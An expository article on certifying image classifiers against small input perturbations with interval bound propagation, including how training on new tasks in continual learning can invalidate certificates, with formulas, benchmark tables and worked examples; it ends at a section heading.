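# Certified robustness by interval bound propagation in continual learning

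## Perturbed inputs and tasks learned in sequence

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier keeps the right label under small changes to the input. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks. The two are hard to combine because the guarantee applies to a network with fixed weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), and continual learning keeps changing them. Interval bound propagation (IBP) produces such guarantees with fairly little computation by passing a whole range of inputs through the network at once.

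### Small changes to an input

An image classifier assigns a label to an image $x$, given as pixel values. A neural network with weights $\theta$ does this by computing a score for each class, called a logit, and returning the class with the highest logit. For handwritten digits there are ten logits. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities but never changes which class ranks highest, so the logits are enough to determine the label.

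A perturbation is a change to the pixels. The usual limit on its size applies to every pixel separately: none may move by more than the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The permitted images then fill a box with the original at its centre,

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}.$$

Even a perturbation within a tiny radius can make a classifier fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and changed it within a radius of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Both versions look like a panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces both images.

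Their explanation is that small changes add up. If a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, an attacker can shift each pixel by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This moves the logit by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 and a radius $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the logit moves by 3.92, although each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average. If this is right, simple classifiers should be vulnerable as well as deep ones, and they are. On MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with a radius of 0.25 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) raised the error rate of a classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9%, on images that people can still read.

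### Attack and proof

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It uses the loss $L$, the penalty that training tries to make small, and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time, and after each step pulls any pixel that has left the box back to the edge:

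$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search could have missed isolated points with higher loss.

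Later results give reason to take that concession seriously. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size, another gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which doesn't use the network's gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One simple cause was rounding. When a network's logits are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to one and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any label, made PGD effective again on one such network.

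Attack accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under a particular attack, is therefore only an upper bound on robustness. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that input, but after a failed attack, other points in the box could still be misclassified. Checking every point is infeasible, because the box around a 784-pixel image has $2^{784}$ corners alone, or roughly $10^{236}$.

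A certificate covers the whole box at once. It is a proof that the correct logit stays above every other logit for all $x'$ in $B_\epsilon(x)$. IBP obtains one from a lower and an upper bound on each logit. The bounds may be loose, so an input can be safe without IBP being able to prove it. Verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists, thus errs in the opposite direction from attack accuracy:

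$$\text{verified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attack accuracy}.$$

### Learning one task after another

The attacks and proofs described so far apply to a network that has finished training. In continual learning, the data arrive in stages, and at each stage the learner has free access only to the current data. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that the central difficulty arises because training on a new task moves the weights to suit the new loss, and probably away from the values that suited the old one. The resulting drop in performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting. Experiments in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic forgetting after even a little new training. Some researchers in the 1980s had hoped that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes might cancel out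 in their effect on old tasks. Forgetting is not explained by a lack of capacity, since the same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

The problem's difficulty depends on what information the model has at test time. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, illustrate this with Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Suppose the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, and the test image is a 2.

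- In task-incremental learning the model receives the image together with the information that it belongs to the second task. It has only to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning every task poses the same question, for instance whether the digit is even or odd. The model must answer "even" without knowing which task the image came from.
- In class-incremental learning the model must pick the 2 out of all ten digits, again without knowing the task. That includes telling it from a 1, although the model never saw the two digits in the same task.

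Methods against forgetting fall into a few families. Replay mixes stored or artificially generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. Weight penalties discourage changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. The best-known such method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), measures importance by the Fisher information, an estimate of how much a small change to a weight would affect the old loss. Gradient projection removes the part of each weight change that would disturb old tasks. Parameter separation gives each task its own part of the network or, in the extreme, its own network. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, gives each task its own weights more compactly.

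van de Ven and his co-authors ran methods from several of these families on Split MNIST in all three settings. The figures are final test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five tasks.

| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per digit | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
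| Separate network per task | 99.6 | not applicable | not applicable |
| All tasks at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The 19.9% is what one would expect from a network that recognises the last two digits and has forgotten the other eight. EWC barely improves on it. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that a penalty can preserve the distinction between 0 and 1 while the network learns 2 and 3, but gives the network no way to compare a 1 with a 2. A high score in the task-incremental column is weak evidence that a method has solved anything difficult, because separate networks for each task cannot forget at all.

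### Average accuracy and backward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, set out the bookkeeping that later work on robustness has kept. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the test accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$, and let $T$ be the number of tasks. Average accuracy and backward transfer are

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}, \qquad \mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

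Take three tasks with these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 98 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 90 | 97 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 80 | 91 | 96 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, $(80 + 91 + 96)/3 = 89$. Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal and equals $((80-98) + (91-97))/2 = -12$, so each earlier task has lost an average of twelve points since the network learned it. Some papers instead report average forgetting, which *ONG* (2025) defines as the drop from the best accuracy that an old task reached. It is 12 in this table. The two measures differ in size when an old task improves for a while before it declines.

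Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A model that has forgotten the first of two tasks, and scores 0% on it and 100% on the second, has the same average accuracy as a model that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second because it learned nothing new. Backward transfer is a net figure, so if a model begins to misclassify ten old test images but corrects its errors on ten others, the changes cancel out.

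Both formulas work equally well on attacked images. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, perturb the test images of every task and measure accuracy again. The choice of attack then matters as much as it does for a single task. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, reprint a result from those experiments for gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores old examples and corrects any training step that would raise the loss on them. On a sequence of rotated digits, GEM combined with a defence against attacks reached an average accuracy of 96.7% on clean images, with a backward transfer of −0.01, or about one percentage point lost. Its average accuracy was 76.5% under PGD and 11.9% under AutoAttack, which is close to guessing among ten digits and shows that a network can keep nearly all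 its old accuracy with almost no robustness.

### The benchmark sequences

Work on robust continual learning repeatedly uses four task sequences, all built from existing image datasets. The table lists the versions Ru and colleagues use.

| Benchmark | What changes from task to task | Tasks | Classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | A fixed random shuffle of the 784 pixels | 10 | 10 |
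| Rotated MNIST | The angle of the digits | 10 | 10 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | A new group of classes of small colour photographs | 10 | 10 |
| Split miniImageNet | A new group of classes from part of ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 10 | 5 |

Benchmarks with the same name can have different numbers of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used 20 tasks throughout, which for CIFAR-100 meant five classes per task, and *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) also uses 20 for both MNIST sequences. The supplement to *SHIELD* describes splitting miniImageNet into 20 groups of five classes, and the experiments use the first ten groups. A longer sequence gives a network more occasions to forget, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the sequences match.

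The same benchmark can also be run in different settings. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), Permuted MNIST is most naturally domain-incremental, since every task has the same ten digits, but it can be run in any of the three scenarios. Krukowski and colleagues give the model the task's identity in their main experiments on all four benchmarks, which is the easiest scenario. Shuffled pixels are also very unlike any change a deployed classifier would meet, and researchers have largely stopped using Permuted MNIST because they consider it too artificial.

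### One certificate, one set of weights

Write $z_j(x';\theta)$ for the logit of class $j$ on input $x'$. A certificate for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ establishes that

$$z_y(x';\theta) > z_j(x';\theta) \quad \text{for all } x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \text{ and all } j \ne y.$$

The weights $\theta$ appear on both sides of the inequality. Learning another task replaces them with $\theta + h$, where $h$ is the weight update, and the proof does not apply to the new network. The inequality may still hold, or it may fail somewhere in the box while $x$ itself is still classified correctly, a failure that ordinary accuracy does not detect. The proof remains valid only for a task whose weights stay frozen, as in a fully separate network.

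The methods against forgetting do not close this gap. Gradient projection comes nearest. In the version that Ru and colleagues start from, the inputs $X$ that old images produce at a layer and the change $\Delta W$ in that layer's weights satisfy $X\,\Delta W = 0$, so the layer's output on those images does not change. But the equation covers only the old images, not the boxes around them, and in practice it holds only approximately. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader point that replay, weight penalties and parameter isolation lack a formal guarantee even for ordinary accuracy, so a safety-critical model needs a complete re-evaluation after each update. That is often too expensive or too slow, and it may be impossible, because rechecking an old certificate requires the old image, and in the stricter forms of continual learning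 the old images are no longer available.

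## How interval bound propagation certifies an input

Deciding exactly whether the correct logit stays highest throughout the box $B_\epsilon(x)$ is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Exact methods can therefore take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. IBP uses a weaker test that takes much less computation. It finds a range for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take on the box, then compares the ranges of the logits.

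### Pushing a box through a layer

A box has a centre vector $m$ and a radius vector $r$, and its coordinate $j$ runs from $m_j - r_j$ to $m_j + r_j$. The input box is centred on the image $x$ and has radius $\epsilon$ in every coordinate.

An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. Any point in the box is $m + d$ with $|d_j| \le r_j$, and the layer's $i$-th output at that point is

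$$\big(W(m+d)+b\big)_i = (Wm+b)_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\, d_j .$$

The sum is largest when every $d_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as $W_{ij}$, and it then equals $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\, r_j$. With all the signs reversed it reaches the negative of that value. The outputs therefore lie in a box with centre and radius

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values. For a logit computed straight from the pixels, the radius is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. That is exactly how far the attacker in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument can move it.

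The common activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid, tanh) never decrease as their input rises, so if a neuron's value lies between $l = m - r$ and $u = m + r$, its smallest and largest possible values after the activation $\sigma$ are $\sigma(l)$ and $\sigma(u)$. For example, a range of $[-1, 3]$ becomes $[0, 3]$ after a ReLU. The centre moves from 1 to 1.5, but the ReLU of 1 is 1, so in deeper layers the centre of the box is generally not the value the original image produces.

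Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The proof that the bounds are sound goes by induction over the layers. Every permitted input lies in the input box by definition. If the values entering a layer lie in the box computed for them, the two rules above place the values leaving it in the next box. At the last layer, every permitted input $x'$ and every class $j$ therefore satisfy

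$$\underline{z}_j \;\le\; z_j(x';\theta) \;\le\; \overline{z}_j .$$

The argument holds however the network was trained, but it uses the exact values of $W$ and $b$ in every layer. Weights given as ranges need a different rule, described in a later section.

### The certified margin

The certified margin of an image with correct label $y$ is

$$M(x) = \underline{z}_y - \max_{j \ne y} \overline{z}_j .$$

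The input is certified if the margin $\underline{z}_y - \max_{j \ne y} \overline{z}_j$ is positive, because then $z_y(x';\theta) \ge \underline{z}_y > \overline{z}_j \ge z_j(x';\theta)$ for every permitted $x'$ and every wrong class $j$. If the margin is zero or negative, the test is inconclusive.

A network with two inputs and two classes shows the calculation. Its first layer is the identity followed by a ReLU, and the second is the identity. The input is $(2, 1)$, the first class is correct, and $\epsilon$ is 0.3.

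| Stage | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Input box | [1.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| After the first layer and ReLU | [1.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 1.3] |
| Logits | [1.7, 2.3] | [0.7, 1.3] |

All the values are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing. The clean margin, the difference between the logits on the unperturbed input, is $2 - 1 = 1$. The certified margin is $1.7 - 1.3 = 0.4$, so IBP certifies the input. Here the bound is exact, because the permitted input $(1.7, 1.3)$ reduces the margin to 0.4. Each unit of radius reduces the certified margin by two units, one for each logit, and at a radius of 0.5 the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ produces a tie.

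Bounding each logit separately loses information when two logits depend on the same neuron. Suppose we change the last layer of the example so that the logits are $h_1 + h_2$ and $2h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the values after the ReLU. On the unperturbed input the logits are 3 and 2, so the clean margin is still 1. Their separate ranges are $[2.4, 3.6]$ and $[1.4, 2.6]$, which gives a certified margin of $-0.2$ and no certificate. But this calculation uses $h_2 = 0.7$ in the first logit and $h_2 = 1.3$ in the second, and no single input can produce both. The difference between the logits is $h_1 - h_2$, which is at least $1.7 - 1.3 = 0.4$.

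In general, let $w_j$ be the row of the last weight matrix that produces logit $j$, and let $m$ and $r$ describe the box entering that layer. Subtracting the rows before taking absolute values gives

$$z_y - z_j \;\ge\; (w_y - w_j)\cdot m + b_y - b_j - |w_y - w_j|\cdot r .$$

Bounding the two logits separately would subtract $(|w_y| + |w_j|)\cdot r$, which by the triangle inequality is at least as large as the $|w_y - w_j|\cdot r$ subtracted in the direct bound. Gowal and colleagues found that training and certifying with the direct bound improved verified accuracy slightly but consistently, especially for networks of limited capacity.

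### Why the bounds are loose

Subtracting logits first helps only in the last layer. In all earlier layers, IBP keeps a range for each neuron and discards information about which values occur together.

A layer that turns inputs $p$ and $q$ into $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ maps a square of inputs to a square of the same size, tilted by 45 degrees. IBP has to enclose the tilted square in an upright one, whose radius is $\sqrt2$ times as large. A second copy of the layer undoes the first and restores the original square, but IBP starts from the enlarged square and enlarges it by the same factor again. Ten such layers with no activations between them leave the input unchanged, but the radius IBP computes is 32 times too large. This is known as the wrapping effect in interval arithmetic.

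Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, derived the size of the error for any network made only of linear layers $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$. The radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs and the radius that IBP computes are

$$\big|W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|W^{(L)}\big|\cdots\big|W^{(1)}\big|\,\epsilon .$$

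Only in the first expression can positive and negative contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two radii the tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact and 1/32 in the ten-layer example. They prove that at random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with a network's width and exponentially with its depth.

ReLU networks have the same problem, and it can prevent IBP from certifying a robust network. In a two-layer example from the same paper, the inputs fill the box $[-1,1]^2$ and the first class is correct. The second logit minus the first never rises above $-0.3$, so the network is robust on the whole box. But IBP's upper bound on this difference is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify it. Even the smallest box that contains all outputs of the first layer and its ReLU includes points that no input can reach, and IBP includes these points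 when it bounds the next layer.

### Training with worst-case logits

IBP bounds are often useless for a network trained in the ordinary way. Training can change that by including the bounds in the loss. IBP training uses the worst-case logits, in which the correct class has its lower bound and every other class its upper bound:

$$\hat z_y = \underline{z}_y, \qquad \hat z_j = \overline{z}_j \ \text{ for } j \ne y .$$

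The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, $\ell(z,y) = \log\big(1 + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{z_j - z_y}\big)$. It falls when the correct logit rises and grows when another logit rises, so $\ell(\hat z, y)$ is an upper bound on the loss at any input in the box. Lowering it therefore tightens the limit on the loss that any attack within the radius can cause. In the base example, the loss is 0.31 on the clean logits $(2, 1)$ and 0.51 on the worst-case logits $(1.7, 1.3)$.

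Gowal and colleagues combined the two losses:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y).$$

They started with $\kappa = 1$, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered it to 1/2. They also gradually raised $\epsilon$ from zero to its target, and an ablation showed that this second schedule was necessary. The target can exceed the test radius, as with their best MNIST network at test radius 0.1, which was trained with a target of 0.2.

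Later training recipes still increase $\epsilon$ gradually. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains for 160 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. The first epoch uses the ordinary loss, the radius grows over the next 80, and the rest use the full radius. A special initialisation keeps the early IBP bounds from exploding. Many researchers were probably wrong to drop the schedule for $\kappa$ as unnecessary. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched a broad range of training settings and found that IBP did best with more time on the clean loss than had become usual.

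In 2018, IBP training raised the best verified accuracy of a single network from 96.33% to 97.77% on MNIST at radius 0.1, from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. An earlier method by Wong and colleagues did better only on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. On a small MNIST network, an epoch of IBP training took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training on PGD attacks, and two minutes for Wong's method.

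These figures come from an exact solver with a time limit, but IBP alone certified nearly as many images. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent for the same networks under both methods. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Radius | IBP alone | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.08 | 97.77 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 95.47 | 95.52 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.79 | 91.95 |
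| MNIST | 0.4 | 84.99 | 85.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.12 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 31.56 | 32.04 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 60.65 | 62.40 |

The looseness of the bounds depends heavily on the weights, and training can remove much of it. Mao and colleagues measured this and found that IBP training brought tightness close to 1, while training methods that use other bounds barely raised it. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds gives worse results than training with IBP. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

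### Mixing attacks into the training loss

Most recent methods weaken the IBP term and add an attack. MTL-IBP trains on

$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(z(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big) + \alpha\,\ell(\hat z,y),$$

where $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the result of a PGD attack. SABR computes IBP bounds on a smaller box placed around an attacked image inside the permitted one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack term in MTL-IBP. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network on attacks. A second network, the student, then learns to give attacked images the probabilities that the teacher gives the clean ones, while the IBP term stays as it was. For task sequences, Krukowski and colleagues developed their own variant of interval training, Interval MixUp.

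These losses no longer bound the worst case, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. The certificates remain valid because a verifier computes them on the full box after training.

The weight $\alpha$ can be very small. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. As Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), clean accuracy and attack accuracy kept rising, while verified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

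### Verified accuracy today

The next table lists the best verified accuracies reported for ReLU networks in 2026, along with each network's clean accuracy, in per cent. The last column gives the result of plain IBP training on the field's standard architecture, a seven-layer convolutional network.

| Dataset | Radius | Verified | Clean | Method and source | Verified, plain IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
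| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.53 | 99.25 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 98.26 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.00 | 98.52 | IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.08 | 79.21 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.84 | 53.69 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 35.35 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 30.67 | 39.75 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 21.60 |

The newer losses raise verified accuracy on colour photographs by about nine points at small radii and by almost nothing at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified accuracy has risen by less than four points in the eight years since Gowal and colleagues' work. SortNet, a different kind of network whose architecture prevents any output from changing by more than the input does, does better at this radius, reaching 40.39%, but falls well behind at smaller radii. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000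 classes and a radius of 1/255, verified accuracy has risen from 6.13% in 2018 to 13.96% in De Palma's experiments.

Small differences in such tables mean little because, as Kaulen and colleagues explain, every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against verified accuracy, yet papers usually report only one choice of settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% clean accuracy and 63.24% verified accuracy, while a later benchmark reported 78.82% and 64.41% for the same method. Neither result is better on both measures, so another method could look good or bad depending on which one it is compared with.

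They propose comparing Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither clean nor verified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They gave each of four methods 300 training runs per benchmark and let an optimiser choose the settings. Much of the newer methods' apparent progress shrank. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contributed to the best combined front. Plain IBP reached 52.59% clean accuracy and 35.09% verified accuracy, compared with 48.94% and 34.97% in an earlier paper. At the small radii the newer methods kept their lead, with SABR better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for verified accuracy.

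Training with different random seeds produced standard deviations of up to half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard smaller differences. By that standard, AD-CERT's 0.49-point lead over plain IBP at 8/255 is too small to count.

A more serious problem with the absolute numbers is that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse almost everywhere. Having fewer images to train on may explain some of that drop, but it is safest to treat the published verified accuracies as somewhat inflated.

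### The cost in clean accuracy

AD-CERT's teacher and student have the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the performance lost by making a network certifiable. The figures from Melis and colleagues are percentages, and the attack is AutoAttack.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, teacher | Clean, student | Attack, teacher | Attack, student | Verified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
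| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The student loses almost no clean accuracy on MNIST, but almost twenty points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In return, its true robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 setting is known to lie between 35.84%, the verified accuracy, and 36.69%, the attack accuracy. The range is much wider for networks trained only on attacks. De Palma ran a strong verifier on such teachers, using 500 test images per benchmark, and could certify 1.2% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, although attack accuracy on the full test set was 73.26% and 41.62%, respectively. Those networks may well be robust on most of the remaining images, but nobody can prove it with a reasonable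 amount of computation.

The comparison understates how much IBP training lowers clean accuracy, because training on attacks already lowers it. On the reduced ImageNet photographs, Gowal and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 51.16% after ordinary training, 48.48% after training on attacks and 15.96% after IBP training.

Mao and colleagues attribute part of the lost accuracy to the constraints that IBP places on a network's weights. For the bounds to be exact across two linear layers with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs in the combined weight matrix can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when $d=10$. These constraints limit the functions the network can represent. Mao and colleagues also found that robustness does not generally require very tight bounds, which helps explain why a very small $\alpha$ works so well at small radii.

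### What tighter verifiers add

A network with looser IBP bounds needs a better verifier after training. The simplest improvement keeps track of how a neuron's output depends on its input. Take a neuron whose value $s$ before the ReLU lies in $[-1, 1]$, and let $z$ be its value afterwards. IBP records only that $z$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so its upper bound on $s - z$ is 1. A linear relaxation keeps three inequalities,

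$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le \tfrac{1}{2}(s+1),$$

and the second one shows at once that $s - z$ is never positive. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, carries linear bounds through the whole network.

Linear relaxations still treat the neurons of a layer separately. Semidefinite relaxations also constrain the products of pairs of neurons, which gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) add constraints for selected pairs only. If all three approaches start from the same neuron ranges and linear constraints, the semidefinite one certifies at least as many images as theirs, and theirs at least as many as the linear one. They also save time by applying the slower methods only to rival classes that a faster method could not rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network,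 this cut the average verification time by up to 86.3% and certified as many images as the semidefinite method alone.

Given enough time, a complete verifier can show that an uncertified image is vulnerable, which none of these relaxations can do. The standard technique, branch and bound, picks a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative and splits the problem into those two cases. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds tighten. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Exhaustive search can also find errors that attacks miss. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that their network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify it as a 2.

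How much a complete verifier adds depends on how the network was trained. For one MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification without branching certified 51.35% of the test images, and complete verification certified 63.24%. For the corresponding network at 8/255, where the IBP term has far more weight, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

Gaining those extra twelve points takes many hours of verification. De Palma estimates that verifying a comparable network on the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 30 hours, after four and a half hours of training. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged, but verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 still took 208 hours. They want the field to concentrate on networks that are quick to verify. Continual learning strengthens their case. If every task learned so far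 is verified again after each new one, a sequence of ten tasks needs 55 verification runs, compared with ten for separate networks.

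## What a weight update does to a certified margin

IBP may certify an image just after the network learns the image's task, then fail to certify it after the next task, for one of three reasons. The network may now mislabel the unperturbed image (a label failure). It may still label the image correctly but misclassify another input in the perturbation box (a robustness failure). Or it may still be robust on the whole box, but the bounds have become too loose to prove it (a proof failure).

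Ordinary testing finds label failures, and a successful attack reveals a robustness failure. A proof failure does not make the classifier less safe, and a tighter verifier may recover the certificate without changing the weights.

### Updates to a small network

The two-input network from the previous section shows each case. Its input is $(2,1)$, the radius is 0.3, both layers are the identity, and the first class is correct. The clean logits are 2 and 1, and the certified margin is 0.4.

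Update A multiplies the second logit by 1.1. The logit's range becomes $[0.77, 1.43]$, so the certified margin falls to $1.7 - 1.43 = 0.27$ and the certificate still holds. For a general factor $c$, the certified margin is $1.7 - 1.3c$ and the clean margin is $2 - c$. The certificate is therefore lost at $c \approx 1.31$, but the label of the unperturbed input does not change until $c = 2$. Between those values, the network misclassifies the permitted input $(1.7, 1.3)$, but a test on the unperturbed input does not reveal this. At $c = 2.5$, the clean logits are 2 and 2.5, so the network misclassifies the unperturbed input too.

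Update B replaces the first row of the first layer, $(1, 0)$, with $(3, -4)$. On the unperturbed input the new row gives $3\cdot 2 - 4 \cdot 1 = 2$, as before. But the neuron's radius grows from 0.3 to $(3+4)\cdot 0.3 = 2.1$, so its range is $[-0.1, 4.1]$ before the ReLU and $[0, 4.1]$ after it. The certified margin falls to $0 - 1.3 = -1.3$. This is a true robustness failure, because on the input $(1.7, 1.3)$ the row gives $5.1 - 5.2 = -0.1$, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the logits are 0 and 1.3.

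Update B changes the row by $(2, -4)$. The product of this change with the input $(2, 1)$ is zero, so the update satisfies the condition $X\,\Delta W = 0$ that gradient projection imposes to protect old tasks. Replaying the unperturbed input would not reveal the damage either, because its loss has not changed.

Update C changes both layers to

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \big(W^{(1)}\big)^{-1} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

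For inputs in the box, the hidden neurons lie in $[2.4, 3.6]$ and $[0.4, 1.6]$. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU has no effect and the second layer undoes the first. Every permitted input gets the same logits as in the original network, but the proof fails because the separate logit bounds are now $[1.4, 2.6]$ and $[0.4, 1.6]$, which give a margin of $-0.2$.

| Network | Clean logits | IBP margin, separate bounds | True worst-case margin | Outcome |
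|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Certified |
| Update A | 2, 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | Certified |
| Second logit times 2.5 | 2, 2.5 | −1.55 | −1.55 | Label failure |
| Update B | 2, 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 | Robustness failure |
| Update C | 2, 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | Proof failure |

### When the proof fails but the network is still robust

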